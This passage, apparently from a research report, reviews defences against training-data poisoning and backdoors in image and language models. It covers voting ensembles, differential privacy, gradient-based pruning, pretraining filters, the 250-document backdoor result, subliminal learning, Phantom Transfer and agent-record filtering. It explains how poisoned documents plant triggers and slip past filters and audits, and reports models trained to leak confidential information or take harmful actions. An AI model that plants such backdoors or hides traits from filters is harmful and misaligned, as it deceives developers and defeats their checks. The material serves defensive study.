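Longer text is harder to certify. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the guarantee for a sentence is no stronger than the weakest guarantee among its tokens. In tests with 20 models trained on human preferences between answers, plain voting guaranteed the first token against nine changes for only 10–46% of prompts. Proving that poison cannot produce one specific harmful answer is easier and may matter more in practice.

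Voting again helped more than Ghitu and Wicker could prove. They poisoned 10% of the preference data with an attack that makes the model insert a chosen name into its answers. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models and less than 6% of the time against the vote of 20 models.

These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All the copies start from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor in that model could change every copy's vote.

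### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Training can also limit each example's influence on a single model. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes each training step as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise.
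4. Use the result to update the model's parameters.

Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Clipping shortens a poisoned example's gradient from length 50 to 1, which is small compared with the noise. But if a batch contains 20 poisoned examples that all push the model in the same direction, their clipped gradients add up to 20, four times the typical noise. Their effect also accumulates across batches, while the noise partly cancels out.

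Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people described in a dataset, but it also limits what poison can do. In its simplest form, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^p, where a smaller p means stronger privacy. Misclassifying an image the attacker has chosen is one such outcome, so adding one poisoned example can multiply its probability by at most e^p.

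For n poisoned examples, the factor grows to e^(np). Suppose p is 0.5 and the model would make the attacker's chosen error 0.1% of the time without poison. One poisoned example can raise that rate to at most 0.16%, and ten can raise it to at most 15%. With 14, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the error rate.

DP-SGD can still reduce the success of larger attacks in practice. Borgnia and colleagues tested it against a gradient-matching attack that used 500 poisoned images. With a little noise, the attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 77%. With five times as much noise, it fell to 1%, but the model's accuracy dropped from 92% to 82%, and an adaptive attack still succeeded 40% of the time. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) combines the two approaches by using augmentation that is itself differentially private.

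### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that most of the poisoned images in a gradient-matching attack have no effect. When they trained a network from scratch with 500 of them in the training data, about 8% of the poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success.

The attacker can change each image only slightly, and few images can be changed enough to imitate the target. During training, the gradients of these few images move away from those of the rest of their class. Their gradients also stay far from one another, because each image started as a different picture. Their loss is not unusually high, so filtering by loss does not catch them.

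EPIC, a defence against poisoning, first trains the network normally for 10 to 30 passes through the data. It then picks 10–30% of each class as representatives, chosen so that every example's gradient is close to that of some representative. An example whose gradient is far from the others tends to represent only itself, and EPIC drops it. EPIC repeats the selection and removal every few passes, comparing only last-layer gradients to save time.

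A theorem shows that if the examples EPIC drops have little effect on the overall gradient, the training loss falls much as it would on the full data. The theorem does not guarantee that EPIC drops the poison.

EPIC did well in its first tests but less well in later ones. The table adds results from *Mendata* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, and from Branch and colleagues (2025). All the tests used CIFAR-10.

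| Year | Attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, EPIC | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gradient matching | 45% | 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 2022 | Gradient-matching backdoor | 79% | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| 2022 | Bullseye polytope, fine-tuned model | 80% | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| 2023 | Gradient matching | 85% | 25% | 92% | 88% |
| 2023 | Gradient-matching backdoor | 89% | 16% | 92% | 88% |
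| 2025 | Gradient matching | 44% | 10% | 95% | 85% |
| 2025 | Narcissus backdoor | 44% | 27% | 95% | 82% |
| 2025 | Bullseye polytope, fine-tuned model | 46% | 42% | 90% | 82% |

The bullseye polytope attack places poisoned images around the target in the network's internal representations. The 2022 and 2025 results for it are almost impossible to reconcile unless the settings differed in some important way. A defender who does not know the attack would have to guess EPIC's settings, including the number of representatives and the length of the warm-up. EPIC also discarded a large share of the clean images in the SAGE tests by Han and colleagues.

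An adaptive attacker would try to make the effective images resemble one another so that none was isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that this would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack, but they did not test it.

EPIC is fast. Training for 40 passes through the data took 22 minutes with it and 15 minutes without it. A competing defence that creates its own poison during training was about as effective but took around two hours.

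### How the methods compare

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee | Accuracy lost in these tests | Main obstacle for large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup and CutMix | Mixing damages the trigger or smooths the boundary | None | Under 1 point, or 5–6 for the strongest augmentations | No direct equivalent for text |
| Partitioned training | Each subset is large enough to learn from | A stated number of changes cannot alter a prediction | 17–34 points on small ImageNet pictures | Every model must run for every token |
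| Clipping and noise | Few poisoned examples | Limits the effect of a few examples, then fades quickly | 1–22 points | Lower accuracy, and a separate gradient for every example |
| Dropping isolated gradients | Effective poison has unusual gradients | Covers the training loss, not the attack | 0–13 points | Needs repeated passes through the data |

EPIC would be hard to adapt to large language model pre-training, which typically uses most documents only once or a few times. The model would already have learned from a document by the time EPIC could identify its gradient as isolated.

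To guarantee protection against the 250 or so documents that can plant a backdoor, partitioning needs at least 500 models that all vote the same way. Each would train on a five-hundredth of the text and be far less capable than one model trained on everything. Using fewer models might still help, but without a guarantee. If a developer split the text among 20 models, each would receive about 12 of the 250 documents, which may be too few for any of them to learn the backdoor.

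## Filtering text for language models

Developers rely mainly on filtering text before training, because few could train hundreds of large language models and combine their outputs by vote. They already filter on a huge scale, mostly to remove spam, broken pages and repetition. Whether the same filters stop poisoned documents depends on how many an attacker needs and how much they differ from ordinary writing.

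### From web crawl to training text

A filtering pipeline is a series of programs, each of which discards some documents and passes on the rest. Developers usually run the programs that need the least compute first, so that the more demanding ones have fewer documents to process.

Filtering often starts with a list of unwanted sites. A program checks each page's web address against the list and drops any page that matches. Like the source controls described earlier, this does little about a bad comment on a reputable site.

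Deduplication removes repeated documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes hashing the text of 245 billion web pages and removing exact copies, which left 97 billion. Near duplicates need a different method, usually MinHash. It splits a document into short overlapping runs of words, applies a hash function to every run and records the smallest result, then repeats this with other hash functions. If 80% of all the distinct runs in two documents appear in both, their smallest results will match for about 80% of the hash functions. Deduplication would catch an attacker who posted the same text 250 times, but not one who varied it.

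Many pipelines next apply rules that limit a document's length, average word length, ratio of symbols to words, and repetition. For an English collection, a small program also estimates the probability that the text is English. These rules remove menus, error messages and keyword spam, but they also remove useful text that looks odd. The Beam developers found that a standard set of rules would have deleted 80–88% of the text in the science, mathematics and programming pages they had selected. They avoided this by sorting the pages by subject and filtering each subject separately.

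*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracked web pages with planted comments through the filters for the Dolma 3 text collection. The pass rates were 28.8% for the rules, 40.4% for the language filters and 47.1% for a quality classifier. If each rate is a share of the pages that passed the previous stage, about 5.5% passed all three. Deduplication made no difference.

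Most of these filters check a document's form rather than its accuracy. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested them on the output of tools that some website owners use against companies that collect their pages for AI training. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Reviewers found faults in 66.5% of a sample of its code, yet 93.6% of the code passed a standard code-filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Other tools, called tarpits, trap data-collecting programs in endless pages of nonsense. Only 16.4% of one set of tarpit pages passed the filters, but adding a full stop to each paragraph raised that to 91.9%.

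The researchers found 564 documents from three such sites already in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a popular filtered collection. They did not test whether any of this text changed how a model behaves.

### Perplexity, classifiers and model judges

The remaining filters use a trained model to read each document. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. In general:

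perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token before seeing it. Random characters have very high perplexity, so this filter catches gibberish well.

Perplexity is averaged over a whole document, so it can hide a short strange passage. If 990 of a document's 1,000 tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20 and the other ten each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, its perplexity is about 22, compared with 20 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20. A filter that scored short passages separately would catch the ten unlikely tokens, but it would also flag part numbers, chemical names and quotations in other languages. Poisoned text that reads fluently might not raise perplexity at all.

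A trained classifier learns from documents that people or other models have labelled. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI company Anthropic, compared several ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Searching for a list of names took the least computation, followed by fastText, which classifies a document by its words and pairs of words, without a full language model. The study also tested a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, and a variation on perplexity that flagged documents that a model trained on harmful text predicted unusually well.

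The most expensive filter Chen and colleagues tested was a model judge, a large language model with written instructions for what to flag. It scored highest on artificial documents, with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned classifier. Running it on everything would have cost too much, so they tried it as a second check after the small classifier. The combined filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones, and that what counts as "harmful" was easier to teach with examples than to describe in a prompt.

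Language models used as judges also have trouble with subtle errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human reviewers who labelled Poison Fountain's output. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92, while the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

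The table compares the stages for a document of 1,000 tokens. The last three compute figures are estimates based on an assumed two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token read.

| Stage | What it catches | What it tends to miss | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list | Pages from known bad sites | Bad text on good sites | One lookup |
| Deduplication | Copies and near copies | Varied text with the same purpose | One hash, or many for near copies |
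| Rules | Broken pages, repetition, keyword spam | Well-formed falsehoods | Simple counts |
| Perplexity, with a 125-million-parameter model | Gibberish | Fluent poison, short odd passages | 0.25 trillion operations |
| Classifier with 395 million parameters | Text like its labelled examples | Kinds of text it was not trained on | 0.8 trillion operations |
| Judge with 70 billion parameters | Content that instructions can describe | Subtle errors, hidden patterns | 140 trillion operations |

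Training a model with 13 billion parameters on the same document takes about 78 trillion operations. Running the classifier on every document would therefore add about 1% to the computation needed to train such a model, while running the judge on every document would take nearly twice as much computation as training.

### 250 documents at every size

Until recently, researchers mostly described the amount of poisoned text in a language model's training data as a share of the total. One earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which is a lot for one person to plant.

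Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each of the eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, for 72 training runs in total.

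The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was then noticeably garbled.

| Poisoned documents | Result for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
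|---|---|
| 100 | The backdoor failed |
| 250 | The backdoor worked at every size, with perplexity increases above 200 |
| 500 | The backdoor worked at every size |

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, and the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Larger models learn more from each example, which may roughly offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

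A second experiment used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Spacing also mattered a little, as the model needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch, perhaps because it had fewer separate updates in which to learn the behaviour.

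Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. In a language-switching test on that model, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the total was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But with 1,000 examples, changing the size of each training update moved the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

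### What weakens the backdoor

Further training on clean data reduced the backdoor's success in several tests. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, and the rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

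Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language-switching models on questions in German with answers in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more cut its success rate to below 30%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this kind of training reduced the success rate almost to zero. But these examples taught nearly the opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does is unlikely to choose such effective ones.

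The main result may also not carry over to more harmful behaviour. Models easily learn to produce gibberish, and the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during training, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they suggest that more complex behaviour may need more poisoned data.

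Later evidence supports that suggestion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that led a model to take a harmful action on a computer. The backdoor survived later training on clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents, however, it worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many documents it worked on 20%, and a different kind of trigger did much better. The number 250 is therefore best read as a warning about how few poisoned documents a simple backdoor can need, not as a threshold for all attacks.

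Souly and colleagues also added the poison to the training data without filtering it. Documents full of random tokens would be easy for a perplexity filter to catch, so fewer than 250 of them might have reached the model in a real pipeline. An attacker with a subtler aim could use more natural text.

### Searching for 250 documents among 260 million

Suppose the largest model is trained on 260 billion tokens from 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

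| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | about 2.6 million | about 257.4 million | about 260 million |

About 1 in 11,600 flagged documents is poisoned. One person reading every flagged document at a minute each would need more than 20 working years and would go for weeks without seeing a poisoned one. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1.2 million for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

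A second filter helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's. With the same rates, it would leave about 26,000 clean documents and 202 poisoned ones, or roughly 1 poisoned document in 130. But two filters that react to the same kinds of odd text will make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

These odds rule out careful review, but a developer can still delete all 2.6 million flagged documents without knowing which are poisoned. This removes 1% of the text, much less than ordinary quality filters remove. The main risk, as with other cleaning, is losing rare but valid text.

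Deletion also doesn't have to be perfect. The 90% filter leaves 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A filter that removed only 60% would leave 100. The pretraining tests did not cover any number between 100 and 250, so the backdoor could start to work anywhere in that range.

An attacker can respond to filtering by planting more documents. If 250 must reach the model, the attacker needs to plant 625 when the filter removes 60% of them, 2,500 when it removes 90%, and 25,000 when it removes 99%. Better filters therefore make the attack take more work and harder to hide, since thousands of related documents are more likely to show up in checks on sources and duplicates. But these figures hold only if the filter's detection rate stays the same, and it could fall close to zero against an adaptive attacker.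 Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, and that developers should also restrict what the finished model can do.

### Removing a known subject

Filtering has worked much better when developers can specify what they want to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a 6.9-billion-parameter model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used harmless but related scientific knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous material.

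The filter had two stages. The first was a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from more than 15,000 relevant papers. Any document with at least two of the terms went on to the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. More than 91% of the documents contained fewer than two terms, so the classifier did not have to process them. In a test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but many of the documents it flagged were harmless.

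The whole filter in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project took less than 1% of the computation used for training. According to the project's online summary, it processed more than 400 million documents. The run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, or roughly 0.03 seconds of processor time per document. About 70% of the computation went into creating labelled data and training the classifier, which a developer could reuse for later collections.

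The table shows the models' scores on multiple-choice and completion tests of the restricted subject, and their average score on four tests of general ability. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice test. In the completion test, the model rates each possible answer separately, which makes guessing harder.

| Filter | Restricted subject, multiple choice | Restricted subject, completion | General ability |
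|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List of terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored about as low as guessing on the completion test, with no clear loss of general ability. Even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the restricted subject, they showed less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use restricted information when it was in the prompt, so filtering would not stop someone who gave the model a search tool.

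Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. After Chen and colleagues removed the documents that their small classifier flagged, accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank by a third. Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not fall significantly.

It is hard to know how widely companies use such filters. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of an open model's training data. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies reveal very little about the details.

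### Filtering single tokens

Deleting a whole document because of one bad paragraph wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They targeted medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and aimed to keep related knowledge such as biology.

A small classifier estimated how likely each token was to be medical, using the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" might belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers then tried two ways of removing the medical tokens: letting the model read them without learning to predict them, and replacing them with a blank marker.

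One study compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, replacing medical tokens left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better as the models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology.

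When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. They could make up for a poor classifier by deleting more text, but the model then lost some useful knowledge. They also warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

### Why unknown poison is harder

These successes depended on labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 papers that experts had chosen as relevant to the restricted subject. The papers came from a dataset and test that cost more than $200,000 to make. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor has no examples to train a classifier on and doesn't know whether the trigger is a word, a topic or a style of writing.

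Text that teaches a subject tends to contain the subject's vocabulary. Someone could write about viruses without using any of the 6,178 terms, but it would be difficult to explain much virology that way. Most people who write about biology are also not trying to get past a filter. Poisoned documents, by contrast, could be about cooking, football and tax law, with nothing in common except the link the attacker wants the model to learn.

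Developers can check whether they have removed a subject by testing the model on it. If the model still answers too many questions correctly, they can lower the classifier's cut-off and train again. They can't test for a backdoor in the same way if they don't know its trigger.

Even when developers know which subject they want to filter out, a text's topic only approximates whether they would want it removed. Rathi and Radford point out that some text may improve a model's dangerous abilities without looking relevant, and their classifier would miss it. Attackers who poison training data deliberately try to create this mismatch between how a text looks and how it affects the model.

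Poisoned documents are easier to find once a developer has confirmed a few. The developer can search for others with the same phrases, source or style, and train a classifier on the confirmed ones, much as SAGE used two known poisoned images to find hundreds more. This works only if the poisoned documents share something the search can detect, and some poison looks harmless even to a capable model judge.

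## Poison that no single example reveals

A model judge can flag a document only if something in it looks wrong. Some training data changes a model's behaviour even though every example in it looks harmless to people and to other models.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, and they usually filter the text first. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait of the teacher that the filtered text never mentions.

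Researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only replies in a strict numerical format. A student model trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than one trained on lists the same teacher produced without the instruction. Other animals and trees gave similar results, as did training on computer code. Harmful tendencies also passed to students through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

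Language models instructed to look for the traits in the data failed to detect them reliably, and people who read many of the examples saw no sign of them.

The traits passed reliably only between models built on the same base model. Lists of numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. This suggests the signal depends on a model's particular parameters rather than on what the numbers mean.

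Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. To see why, suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 1. Its output on number prompts is their sum, and its preference for owls is the first parameter alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first parameter to 3, so its output on number prompts rises from 2 to 4. A student that starts from the original model and learns to output 4 raises both parameters equally, to 2. This doubles its preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers. A model that starts with parameters of 1 and 3 already outputs 4, so training on the same data doesn't change it.

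The theorem covers a single step, and the effect is fragile in practice. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also transmitted a hidden trait when they trained every parameter, although it later disappeared in six of nine runs.

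### Phantom Transfer and the filters

An attack that works only between copies of one base model is of limited use, because the attacker has to know which model the victim will train. *Phantom Transfer*, first released in February 2026 and since revised, describes an attack that also works between different base models. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favour a chosen target, had it write short answers to ordinary questions, and removed the answers that seemed to refer to the target.

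The main targets were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. The researchers trained four models from three developers on the answers, then asked each model in 50 ways for its favourite religion, leader, president or country. Over 32 training runs, the models named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean answers. The attack may work across model families because models learn similar associations between wording and subjects, though the researchers have not identified the features responsible.

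Success was hard to predict. In a separate test with a larger model and 30 public figures as targets, the rate at which the model named the target rose by at least 10 percentage points for 11 of the 30. It rose by 54 points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for George Orwell.

The researchers tested two kinds of filter, each in an ordinary and an informed version. The word-frequency filter removed examples containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset, which in the informed version was a clean copy of the same dataset. The ordinary model judge read a sample, listed suspicious themes and checked every example for them. The informed judge instead had a description of the target and of how the researchers had made the data. The table shows the share of examples that each filter flagged.

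| Data | Word frequency | Word frequency, informed | Model judge | Model judge, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor with a trigger word | 100% | Not reported | 100% | Not reported |
| Phantom Transfer, Catholicism | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Phantom Transfer, Reagan | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Phantom Transfer, Stalin | 4.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Phantom Transfer, UK | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
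| Clean answers | 3.6% | Not reported | 7.8% | Not reported |

The word filter flagged the poisoned data about as often as clean data, and the ordinary judge flagged it less often. Much of what the word filter removed was computer code, because of its formatting. The informed judge found some real traces, such as an answer in the UK data that listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party. Deleting such answers was not enough, because the remaining answers still carried the preference.

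An informed judge can work well when there is a pattern to describe. In a separate test, the researchers rebuilt two attacks that encode the answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent-looking replies. A judge given the code found all 1,035 encoded examples in each dataset and flagged none of the 1,035 ordinary ones.

### Paraphrasing and other screens

The next table shows how often models still named the target after each defence, averaged over four models and four targets.

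| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Deleting 10% of examples at random | 56% |
| Word frequency | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 53% |
| Model judge | 53% |
| Model judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36% |

Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrote every answer, helped most, reducing the success rate by about a third compared with random deletion. But the results were uneven. For GPT-4.1 mini, the success rate of the Reagan attack fell from 78% to 24%, while that of the UK attack rose from 36% to 52%.

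The researchers also tried four screens that look for unusual groups or outliers among the examples' representations: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and an isolation forest. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 mini still named the target 30–82% of the time. This was a hard test for such screens because every example was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for comparison. The representations also came from a general-purpose text model that had not trained on the poison, whereas most of these screens need a model that has.

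The last screen was a classifier trained on clean examples and on poisoned examples for all four targets, which is far more information than a real defender would have. It still sorted at most about 40% of test examples into the correct group out of five, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 mini on only the examples the classifier labelled clean.

| Target | Attack success after random deletion | Attack success after the classifier |
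|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 0% |
| UK | 36% | 36% |

The classifier stopped only the Stalin attack, whose examples it had also been best at recognising.

### Audits of the trained models

Because the filters failed, the researchers also audited models trained on the pro-Reagan data. They asked each model questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and used a second model to judge whether something seemed off. The second model flagged the poisoned models in 100% of cases and an unpoisoned control in 30%.

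The judge was much worse at identifying the problem than at detecting that there was one. Depending on the model, it recognised an attempt to steer opinions in 0–60% of cases and mentioned Reagan in 0–40%. Petri, an automated auditing program that holds longer conversations with a model, gave the poisoned models scores close to the control's.

Direct questioning did far worse on backdoored models, which favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. It flagged the four models in 20%, 10%, 80% and 0% of cases, compared with 10% for the control, and never identified the backdoor. The questions did not mention Reagan, so they were unlikely to trigger the preference. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten evaluations per model. The only control was a Gemma model, although two of the four poisoned models were versions of GPT-4.1.

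An ordinary test of ability might have hinted at the poisoning. GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on clean answers written by Gemma, but 23–36% after training on Gemma's poisoned answers. Such a drop would give a developer reason to investigate, though it would not reveal the poison's target. When GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, the drop was much smaller, from 70% with clean answers to 56–63% with poisoned ones.

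### How much poison the attack needs

Most of the main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned, which few attackers could arrange. The answers were also very short, and training on thousands of them makes a model terse, which would suit only some products. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the examples but did not formally test this with human reviewers.

Ordinary backdoors can work with a nearly fixed number of poisoned documents, about 250 in one set of experiments, regardless of how much clean text surrounds them. Phantom Transfer's effect depended instead on the share of the data that was poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Poisoning the same 40% of a collection of 260 million documents would take 104 million poisoned documents, so the attack is a poor way to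 corrupt a web-scale dataset. A fine-tuning dataset from a single supplier is a more realistic target.

The attack also worked better when the prompts were more open-ended. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for moderately open-ended prompts. The teacher has more choices of wording in a story than in a sum, so there is more room for a hidden preference. Mixing in clean data weakens the attack, but the defender needs a lot of data known to be clean.

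### Removing harmful actions from agent data

Developers also train models on records of AI agents using software tools, and they can delete any harmful steps first. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested whether that makes the records safe by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about 1,000 records. In one set, the agent sometimes took harmful actions, such as slowing down another program without permission. To make another set, Dixit used a language model to remove those actions from the same records. Dixit also had models write records that were harmless from the start.

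The table shows how often the trained models leaked confidential information in a simulated scenario unrelated to the training tasks.

| Training records | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
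| Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmful actions included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. However, about half of the increase over the original model also appeared with Gemini's harmless records, so the harmful intent cannot account for all of it. The rest may come from the order of the remaining steps or the tool names, which the study did not separate.

The evidence is narrow, since the study used one model and each key test relied on a single prompt. The fine-tuned models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests, and blackmail rates stayed below 3% for all of them. The training records also left out the written reasoning that agents usually produce between actions.

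In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data weakened Phantom Transfer, but it can strengthen a poison that contains a trigger. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

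Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue number lists for a user named Michael. The replies contained only numbers. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked them ordinary questions.

After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never for other names. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still gave 0%, so longer training does not explain the difference. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%.

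With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate was zero when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned. It peaked at about 59% when 30% were poisoned, although a repeat of the experiment gave a lower peak at a slightly different share of poisoned lists. Removing the names from all the lists eliminated the effect, as did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers. Replacing only half of the clean lists weakened the effect.

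The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the label "7". The fine-tuning data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%.

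When trained without the clean images, the network classified almost every patched digit from 0 to 4 as "7", but also 83.5% of the unpatched ones, which any accuracy test would reveal. Including the clean images corrected the errors on unpatched digits but left a backdoor that also worked on digits the attacker had never poisoned.

The effect does not appear with every kind of poison. A dataset of risky financial advice made models misaligned without any clean data. Adding a trigger and clean examples mainly confined the bad behaviour to prompts containing the trigger. All the language-model experiments used small models fine-tuned on artificial data, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs in larger models or in pre-training.

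### A regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while penalising large weights. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. The penalty then determines how much weight each feature gets.

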